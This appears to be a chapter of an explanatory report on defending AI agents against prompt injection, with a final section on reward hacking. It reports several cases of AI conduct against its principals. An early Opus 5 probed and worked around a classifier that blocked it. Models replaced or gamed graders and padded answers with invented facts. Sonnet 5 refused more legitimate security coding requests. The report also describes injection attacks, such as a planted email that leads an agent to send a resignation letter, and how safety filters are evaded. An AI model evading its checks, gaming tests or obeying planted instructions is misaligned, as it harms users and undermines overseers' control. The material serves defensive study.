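OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats the planted text as a command and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

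### Retraining Atlas on successful attacks

OpenAI found this injection with an automated attacker, a language model it trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the agent. The attacker tests each draft in a simulator, receives a record of how the agent reasoned and acted, and revises the draft before settling on a final version.

When the attacker finds a new kind of injection that works, OpenAI uses adversarial training to teach the agent to ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's task. The training concentrates on attacks that the current agent fails to resist. OpenAI also uses the record of each attack to revise the monitoring, the model's safety instructions and other safeguards. The attacker then targets the updated agent. In December 2025, after the attacker had found a new class of injections, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a retrained agent.

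Training on the injections that the attacker finds may protect the agent against similar ones, but it may not help against kinds the attacker never tried. OpenAI is counting on its advantages over outsiders. It can read the agent's private reasoning, it knows the defences, and it has a great deal of computing power for the search. OpenAI reports that its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in outside reports or in the company's own tests with human attackers, including some that led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. But the company published no success rates from before and after the retraining, so its account doesn't show how much safer Atlas became.

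OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and calls the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its stated goal is to make attacks harder and more expensive. It also asks users to limit the risk by staying logged out of sites the agent doesn't need, checking requests for confirmation and giving narrow instructions. An agent told to handle the inbox however it sees fit is easier to mislead than one with a specific task.

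### Uneven progress between releases

Some developers publish much more about prompt injection than others. VentureBeat compared their safety documents from the first half of 2026. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, against known attacks, and Google gave none for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic reported results for four kinds of work, with repeated attempts for most of them, so its models are the easiest to track over time.

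On the Gray Swan benchmark, the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The rate for OpenAI's models hardly changed between releases, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. These figures don't measure OpenAI's work on Atlas, because the Atlas agent is a separately trained version with its own safeguards.

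The table below shows Anthropic's July browser tests, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. All four models had extended thinking on, which lets them reason before they act.

| Model | Released (2026) | Successful attempts, no filters | Environments with a success, no filters | Successful attempts, with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | June | 29.7% | 71 | 0% |
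| Sonnet 5 | June | 0.93% | 9 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | July | 3.70% | 11 | 0% |

The drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is large, but progress from release to release has not been steady. Anthropic had found Opus 4.8 "somewhat less robust" than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, including prompt injection. Earlier in the spring, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of those results, reports that attackers succeeded in one of 148 browser environments when no filters were in place, compared with about 80% of them for Opus 4.6 and 55% for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5, released two months after Mythos Preview, failed in more than half of the July environments. Anthropic had changed the test in between, so harder attacks may account for some of the difference.

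Mythos 5 also shows that resistance in one setting may not carry over to another. When it came out, Anthropic reported that it had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. But if a company had chosen it for a browser agent because of that result and run the agent without filters, attackers could have hijacked it in 71 of 129 environments.

These reversals suggest that a developer has to train resistance into each new model and test it again, since other changes in training may weaken it. A company that relies on correction alone should repeat its own injection tests before moving to a newer model, even if that model is better at everything else.

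The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) responded to the July figures in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He thinks that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The figures support his view of specific cases, but they can't settle whether general prevention is possible.

### What the two filters check

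The last column of the table shows the results with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode combines probes with an action classifier. The probes check each tool result, which is the content returned when the agent opens a page, reads a file or fetches an email, and the classifier checks what the agent tries to do next.

In the resignation example, probes like these might flag the attacker's email when the agent opened it. If they missed it, the classifier could still block the letter to the chief executive. An attack has to get past both filters, and a message that looks innocent enough to pass the probes may still lead to a suspicious action.

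In the browser tests, the filters almost completely made up for Opus 4.8's weakness. Of 1,290 attempts, about 406 (31.5%) succeeded without filters and one succeeded with them. Anthropic never runs its Claude Cowork product without probes, so the 31.5% rate doesn't measure the risk that Cowork users faced.

No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with filters on, but the test was too small to show how much safer Opus 5 and its filters are than Opus 4.8 and its filters. About 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without filters. If the filters stopped the same share of attacks as they did for Opus 4.8, the expected number of successes would be about 0.12, so a perfect score was likely even without better filters.

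A developer can improve a filter without retraining the model it protects. In an earlier browser test with 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic compared old and improved safeguards on four models. The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with the improved ones. For Sonnet 4, a much older model, the rates were 13.8%, 10.7% and 2.0%. A company that can't move to a newer model can therefore still benefit from better safeguards.

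Filters have been less effective elsewhere. When Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, safeguards cut attackers' success rate within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat. In the July tests of Opus 4.8 on similar work, probes cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded only from 7.14% to 5.11%. Those tests used probes without the action classifier, so they don't show how well the two filters would have worked together.

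### A stronger attacker and a larger test

In September, Anthropic published new results with Fable 5.1, and some were much worse for Opus 5 than the July figures. The Gray Swan benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and attackers with 15 attempts now succeeded 4.8% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.0% in July. The rate for Fable 5.1 was 1.0%, down from 6.5% for Fable 5. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

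Contestants often tailor an attack to the model they are targeting, so models from the public contests tend to do worse on the benchmark than models that nobody has attacked yet. Anthropic now leaves out the contest models to make the comparison fairer.

Gray Swan had also built a stronger version of Shade, its automated attacker for coding agents, by training it longer and on more varied attacks. As before, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

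| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts without probes | With probes | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |

In July, the older attacker succeeded in only 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5. That low rate depended heavily on which attacker was used. Even with probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded against the model at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

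Anthropic considers this test, like the earlier one, easier for the attacker than real conditions, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test. The results are more useful as a warning about the earlier test than as a forecast of how often attacks will succeed in practice.

The probes removed four-fifths of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but only a fifth of those on Sonnet 5. If the model and the probes failed independently, the probes would remove about the same share for every model. A likely explanation is that the attacks subtle enough to fool Sonnet 5 are also the ones that probes tend to miss. If so, a developer can't estimate the combined risk by multiplying the model's failure rate by the filter's, and has to test the two together.

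The September results also corrected a mistake Gray Swan had found, which was that some runs labelled "without thinking" had let the models reason before acting. In the computer-use tests, the July figure for Opus 5 without thinking was 0.39%. With the setting fixed, it rose to 3.57%, compared with 0.18% when the model could reason first. A company that turns reasoning off to save time or money may therefore get a much more vulnerable agent. In the July browser tests, however, Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable with thinking on.

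### When one filter sends work to a weaker model

Many of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 actually succeeded against another model. Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, has misuse safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. When its hacking classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, the model with the poor browser results in July. The September tests were Anthropic's first prompt-injection tests to include these handovers, which users also experience.

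Without probes, the older coding attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. However, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks it answered succeeded. None of the older attacker's attempts succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, and neither did any of the stronger attacker's in the 2,826 cases that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

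Those zeros may make Fable 5.1 look more robust than it is. Attacks on coding agents often resemble hacking, so the classifier probably kept many of the more aggressive ones from reaching Fable 5.1. Still, the classifier was exposing users to a more vulnerable model during attacks.

Sonnet 5 is a rough control. None of its requests in the older coding test went to another model, and its attack success rate stayed at about 0.3% from July to September. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5, whose attack success rate rose from 0.56% to 2.68%.

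A similar pattern appeared in the September browser tests, which used 110 environments and ten attempts in each. Without filters against injection, 29 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, or 2.64%. Opus 4.8 took over in about 11% of attempts, but these accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. Attacks succeeded in roughly one in six attempts where Opus 4.8 took over, compared with fewer than one in a hundred where Fable 5.1 worked alone. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

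The handovers did no measurable harm on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks succeeded about equally rarely against both models, so whether a handover matters depends on the attack. Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact. A developer can reduce the problem by handing flagged requests to a model that resists injection at least as well as the first one.

With auto mode on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of the 110 browser environments. However, Anthropic reused these attacks from tests against Opus 4.7. The result shows that the system resists attacks that worked on an older model, but an attacker who could adapt to Fable 5.1 and its filters might do better. The test also changed between July and September, which makes progress hard to measure. Fable 5 scored 6.04% in September, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model, scored 29.7% on the July set.

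### The newest models

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model, released in September, as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The model's system card reports similar or better results on every injection test, but also that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Text that a user pastes into a message could be one weak point. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists the handling of such text among the model's differences from Opus 5. Because pasted text is part of the user's own message, a model may have more trouble telling it apart from a genuine request, and probes that inspect only tool results would not examine it.

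Small models have improved too. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. Haiku 5.5's improvement and Sonnet 5's strong browser results are a good sign for companies that run cheap models on large volumes of untrusted text.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). A direct injection comes from the person typing to the model, while an indirect one is hidden in material the model reads. Browser agents mostly face the indirect kind, and a 97.13% score means about one attack in 35 gets through.

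An attack success rate of one in 35 may be acceptable if an agent rarely meets an attack, but attackers can try again. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with one attempt, and more than six times as often with 15. GPT-6 Sol's one-in-35 rate comes from a different test, so its similarity to GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate doesn't show that OpenAI's models have stopped improving.

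Attacks also still succeed against the newest models. The security company PromptArmor built a benchmark from longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor says no attack in any other known benchmark has succeeded against that model. The company has a commercial interest in showing that agents need protection, but one verified success is enough to show that a model is not immune.

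### Delay and false alarms

To judge a filter, a team also needs to know how often it interrupts legitimate work and how much time it adds. Anthropic's July and September injection results cover only how many attacks succeed.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a filter is quite accurate, because most of what an agent reads is harmless. As a hypothetical example, suppose one in 10,000 items contains an injection, and a probe catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items. In a million items, it would catch 90 of the 100 injections and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of its warnings would be real. A person whose agent reads 200 items a day would see a false alarm about every five days, which many people would accept. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would see about two a day, and some users would probably start to ignore the warnings or turn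 the filter off.

The checks also take time, since the probes have to finish before the model acts on what it has read, and the classifier has to finish before the action goes ahead. If each action waits half a second for approval, a task with 60 actions takes 30 seconds longer. That hardly matters for a job that runs overnight, but it would annoy someone watching the agent fill in a form.

An agent may also try to get around a filter that blocks it by mistake. During internal use at Anthropic, a classifier that screened proposed code changes wrongly blocked an early version of Opus 5. The model ran the classifier itself, split up its input to find the part that triggered the block, and worked around the classifier. Anthropic saw attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, but they are still a reason not to give an agent access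 to the filter that checks it.

Adversarial training may have a similar drawback if learning to distrust instructions in what it reads also makes a model warier of its user. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was better than its predecessor at resisting injection but refused more legitimate coding requests related to security. It was also much better at refusing malicious requests, so its extra caution may come from being trained to refuse those instead.

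The usual alternative to an action classifier is to ask the user, but users may approve requests without reading them closely. Penligent, a security company, cites Anthropic's finding that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who almost always clicks "yes" is likely to stop reading closely, and could then approve an action that an attacker planted. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default in its coding agent, so a classifier now makes many of the decisions that users used to be interrupted to make.

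## Prompt injection: limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Adversarial training and learned filters reduce the chance that an attacker will hijack an agent. A team can also assume some attacks will succeed and restrict what a hijacked agent can do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends putting more effort into such restrictions. Its argument starts from an older flaw that programmers learned to fix.

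### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL is a language in which programs give commands to databases. A carelessly written website might look up a customer by pasting whatever a visitor types into a command:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Ann'`

Suppose a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name. The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer's record.

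Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The database never treats that text as part of the command, so it searches for a customer with that text as their name and finds nobody. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010, when few websites had protected themselves, and became rare after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He worries that developers are about to repeat this history with prompt injection.

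Language models have no equivalent of a parameterised query, which keeps commands separate from data. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark where the CV begins and train the model to ignore commands after that point, but nothing enforces the separation.

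David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. He thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection, and that they should rely mainly on ordinary code to limit what the system can do.

### Whether a missing boundary means frequent failures

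Like most of the impossibility proofs, this argument shows why failures remain possible, but not how often they occur. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which attackers faced no filters. They succeeded in 0.09% of attempts against recent Claude models and 19% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All of these models lack a built-in boundary between instructions and data, so its absence can't explain the difference.

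A low attack success rate can rise when attackers improve. In coding tests, a stronger automated attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from under 1% to 91%. A parameterised query, by contrast, works equally well against SQL injection however skilled the attacker is. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* cites a discouraging precedent in image recognition, where researchers have tried for more than a decade to stop slightly altered images from fooling models and have not solved the problem.

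OpenAI compares agents with employees and gives much the same advice as David C. It reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering. Filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, because recognising one is like recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Companies know that some customers will deceive their support staff, so they limit what each employee can do. OpenAI suggests subjecting an agent to the controls that a person in its position would need.

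An agent may need tighter limits than an employee. A message that hijacks one copy of an agent will probably work on many others, while a story that fools one clerk may not fool the next. Employees also tend to notice when a task has changed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. An employee would refer the renewal to someone with authority to sign contracts, but the agent might pay it. A spending cap wouldn't help if the supplier and the amount were both permitted, so the company also needs to require separate approval for new commitments.

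### How CaMeL handles one request

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the closest thing agents have to a parameterised query. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it with a request to send Bob a document he asked for at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

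One language model, the planner, sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program, roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
title    = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch(title)
send(document, to=address)
```

A second model, the reader, answers the two questions about the notes. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the reader may be fooled, but it has no tools, so it can't send anything. The planner never receives the notes, so the instruction can't add a step to the program.

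Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out a gap in it. An attacker who can write in the notes can get the reader to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The program then runs as planned and sends the document to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example of a similar leak, in which the reader copies private notes into a reply that the plan then sends.

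CaMeL closes this gap with an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the planner's code line by line and records where each value came from. When the interpreter reaches the last line, its records show that the address came from the notes, which an outsider might have edited. It then checks a policy before sending the email. If the address is on the user's list of trusted contacts, the interpreter sends the document automatically; otherwise, it can ask the user to approve the message. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that such policies can also stop confidential documents from reaching unauthorised recipients, even when the reader took the address from a malicious source.

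The interpreter and its policies are deterministic limits, but they leave several risks:

- An attacker can change the title in the notes, so that Bob receives the wrong document. A policy on who may read each file would stop this only if the file is off limits to Bob.
- If the user asks for a summary of the notes, a hidden instruction can still make the summary false.
- Untrusted text can influence which step the program takes. Suppose the plan sends a document to the whole company if the notes call it urgent, and otherwise only to Bob. Both addresses come from the user and count as trusted, but whoever wrote the notes chooses between them.

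*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* confirms that tags that track only data, and not these choices, are not enough to secure every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to track the choices as well. FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, has an option that loosens protection by letting simple values such as yes or no past a policy, because an attacker can do only limited harm with one. Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, notes that the FIDES developers left this option off in their own evaluation.

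Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles with such rules himself and is nervous about asking ordinary users to think about them.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks, such as paying bills and posting messages, while some of the material they read contains injections. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare results for OpenAI's older GPT-4o, using figures that CaMeL's developers published. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran CaMeL with several other models on 57 of the benchmark's tasks. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

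| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% |

CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on the median task, but it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 57.7% to zero.

The losses varied widely by type of task. With CaMeL, Haiku 4.5 completed as many travel tasks as before (55%), but its score on tasks in the messaging program Slack fell from 95% to 24%. Many of the Slack tasks depend on what the agent finds along the way. In one, the agent must do everything on a to-do list at a web address, but CaMeL's planner can't see the list, so it can't write a program to carry it out. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on undefended agents succeeded most often on requests like this, where the user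 lets outside text determine what the agent does. CaMeL therefore tends to fail on the tasks where an ordinary agent is most vulnerable to attack.

AgentDojo probably understates this cost. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it works. Their benchmark has 60 longer tasks, all of which require this. The agent also encounters instructions it should follow, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. They report severe losses for CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan.

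Programmers could ban website visitors from supplying SQL commands without losing anything, because websites almost never need them. A similar ban on instructions in the text an assistant reads would make it less useful, because people often want it to act on what it reads.

Some defences reduce task completion much more when the tasks are harder. Progent, which limits an agent's tools according to the user's request, lowered completion rates by at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo. On the harder AgentDyn, it cut GPT-4o-mini's rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE, which allows a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it traces back to the user, cut the same model's rate only to 43.3%, and attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. ROPE's results are promising, but several of the researchers who ran this comparison also developed it, and it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate by almost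 12 points.

CaMeL also takes work to set up. Its planner writes code to handle each tool's output before seeing any, so it needs a description of the output format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add these descriptions for every tool, but treats this as a modest, one-time job.

The GPT-4o figures give a rough estimate of when CaMeL is worth using. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, each worth $1 when completed, and one of them contains an attack. CaMeL prevents 0.58 successful attacks on average and loses about 294 completed tasks. Ignoring the cost of extra tokens, it pays for itself if a successful attack costs more than about $510. If training had already cut the attack success rate to 1% and CaMeL still lost as many tasks, the break-even figure would be about $29,000. Training that reduces the flaw therefore makes this kind of containment harder to justify, except where a single attack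 could be extremely expensive.

### Designs that restrict the agent's job

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes six designs, and CaMeL is an example of one of them. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. Each design achieves this by giving up some of the flexibility of a general-purpose agent.

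| Design | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that nobody anticipated |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Changing course after reading |
| Map-reduce | Isolated models each read one item and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that need a free-form answer about each item |
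| Dual LLM | A planner passes along the output of a tool-less reader without seeing it | Decisions that depend on what the text contains |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Tasks too unpredictable to program in advance |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Answers that depend on how the user put the request |

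Context minimisation defends against a malicious user rather than a hidden instruction. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a huge discount, the system can turn the request into a database search and delete the customer's message. The model then writes its reply from the search results alone.

In the paper's example of an assistant that organises files, an action selector would be immune to instructions hidden in the files, but it would lose most of the model's ability to search by meaning. With plan-then-execute, the assistant might commit to just two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. A hidden instruction could still make the assistant use those commands to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

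Map-reduce suits file sorting better. The system gives each file to a separate model that can only answer with a category, such as "tax" or "travel". A malicious file can end up in the wrong folder, but it can't affect how the system treats any other file. The design works because each file can be sorted independently. It wouldn't suit an assistant that has to draft a reply from ten related emails.

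When an assistant answers questions from a database, the system can keep injections in the data away from the model by having it write its code in advance and never showing it the results. But the model then can't tell when the results don't answer the question, so it can't respond by trying another search.

### Rules for combining permissions

Teams that don't want to redesign an agent can follow simpler rules about what it may do. David C recommends one from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the user isn't allowed to send mail from the user's account, so the agent shouldn't be able to either after reading the stranger's message. This rule would have stopped the Atlas agent from sending the resignation letter that a planted email prompted. But it would also stop an agent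 from paying an invoice that a supplier had emailed, which is the kind of errand people want to hand over.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft. Fowler's acquaintance removed the third by cutting the email agent off from the internet.

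Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to attacks that do damage without stealing anything. In a single session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that can read web pages and delete the user's files, but can't send anything out, passes Willison's test. It fails Meta's because instructions on a web page could make it delete everything. Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised.

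Meta lists several ways to make an email agent comply. It can read mail only from trusted senders, work without real private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent can sometimes switch between combinations during a session. For example, it might browse the internet first and then open internal company systems, provided it loses the ability to communicate externally at that point.

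These rules are easier to apply than CaMeL because a team can check them against a list of permissions, but they are also cruder. CaMeL can let an agent read a stranger's message and still email a trusted colleague, while the privilege rule forbids this. Meta presents its rule as a stopgap until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, and accepts that some popular uses will be hard to fit within it.

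### Asking the user

Meta's rule and CaMeL's policies both rely on human approval when an agent needs to do something they would otherwise forbid. Anthropic's figures from August 2026 suggest that approval is often weak protection. By then, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, were approving 97% of permission requests, and the company ran an experiment to test whether people notice the dangerous ones.

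A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

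The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that its classifier was better. But those factors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Human review also added almost nothing to the classifier, since testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections will be about taste, not safety. Still, an agent that fixes its plan in advance could ask the user to approve the whole plan once instead of approving dozens of separate steps.

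Even a careful user can miss an attack when approving a message. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes a hijacked email assistant that hides stolen information in a draft using invisible characters, so the user approves a message that looks ordinary. Checking a message is also harder when the assistant reads it aloud than when the user can read it at a desk.

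### What products do, and what users lose

OpenAI and Anthropic say they use a mix of limits, filters and confirmations in their products. OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Like CaMeL, Safe Url focuses on where information is going, but it doesn't require a program for the whole task in advance. It also covers searches in Deep Research and links that the Atlas browser opens.

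OpenAI makes its strictest limits optional. It extended Lockdown Mode from business plans to personal accounts in June 2026, but says most users don't need it. The mode cuts off live connections to other apps. Company administrators can allow particular apps, and particular actions within them, so an employee who needs one connection can keep the mode on. For a narrower limit, developers can restrict the internet access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to a list of approved sites.

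*Agent security in the enterprise* makes much the same distinction between deterministic limits and learned filters for companies that build their own agents. OpenAI advises them never to rely on a reviewing model alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically. In its coding example, an agent fixing a bug finds instructions in the project to disable a security test. The agent may propose the change, but it has no permission to merge it, and the project's own rules block it. The company loses some time, and a person has to review each fix before it goes live.

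Claude Code can run inside a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability. By default, Claude Code also uses a classifier that can block its actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In October, Anthropic announced that the classifier would also become the default in most Claude apps, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

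Before the classifier became the default in Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. OpenAI warns that controls that get in the way of legitimate work can push people towards less closely governed tools. A team that compares these designs by benchmark scores alone will therefore miss one drawback of restricting an agent, which is that users will give some of the tasks it can't do to an agent with no restrictions.

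## Reward hacking: repairing the grader, penalising exploits, or limiting what they teach

Unlike prompt injection, reward hacking needs no attacker, because a model can pick it up from its own training.

In *Steering RL Training*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The model writes a solution, and the training program calls a function named `run_tests()` to check it. But the model's code can replace that function with one of the same name that checks nothing, so any solution passes.

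The prompt included the function's name but no hint that the model could replace it. Before training, the model tried some version of this trick in 0.09% of its answers. After training, 79% of its answers to new problems passed only because it had replaced the tests. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still replaced the tests.

### How a rare exploit becomes a habit

The researchers used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each problem 16 times, and the algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and answers that score below it less likely.

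*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses the same coding task, with 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for passing the tests. Suppose that 15 honest attempts at a hard problem fail, and the sixteenth answer replaces the tests. The honest attempts score 0.5 each and the exploit scores 3.5, which is 2.8 points above the average of all 16. If eight of the honest attempts had solved the problem, the exploit and each honest solution would be only 1.3 points above the average.

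Even a very rare exploit will turn up during training. *Steering RL Training* used 256 answers per training step, so an exploit attempted in 0.09% of answers should appear once every four or five steps. The model settled on the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps.

The example also suggests that models should hack less when they can solve more of the problems honestly, and Wong and colleagues found this. When the untrained model could solve 20% of the problems, every unmonitored training run ended in hacking. When they mixed in easier problems, so that it could solve 49%, 60% of runs ended in hacking.

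Models also differ in how readily they apply the habit to new exploits, even when they are about equally able to find them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and testing them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

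Much larger models learn the same behaviour. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. One model described a way to pass without doing the work, then wrote, "This hack can satisfy the test."

### Closing the loophole

The obvious remedy is to fix the grader. In the LeetCode task, a programmer could run the tests in a separate process that the model's code can't touch. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B without the loophole, it hardly ever hacked and became better at solving the problems.

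This repair counts as correction when a developer makes it before training, because the exploit no longer scores well and so training doesn't reinforce it. The same arrangement can serve as a deterministic limit after deployment. An agent without permission to change the tests can't make broken code pass by rewriting them.

Finding the loopholes is the harder part. NIST, the American standards agency, points out that an agent that can run code can reach a good score in many ways the test's designer didn't intend. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations, even though specialists designed them. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that almost any grader is hackable in principle, and these evaluations show that capable models do find loopholes.

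Some graders have no single faulty line to fix. Wong and colleagues built two more environments with such graders. In one, the model answers medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis. It earns 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and half a point for agreeing with a patient who is wrong, much as a human rater might be lenient toward an answer they like. Qwen3-4B learned to agree with patients.

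In the other, the model writes short biographies and earns credit for the number of facts, the share of them that are true, and overall quality. It learned to hack this reward by padding the biographies with invented facts. The developer could remove the credit for the number of facts, but the model would then probably leave out detail that readers want.

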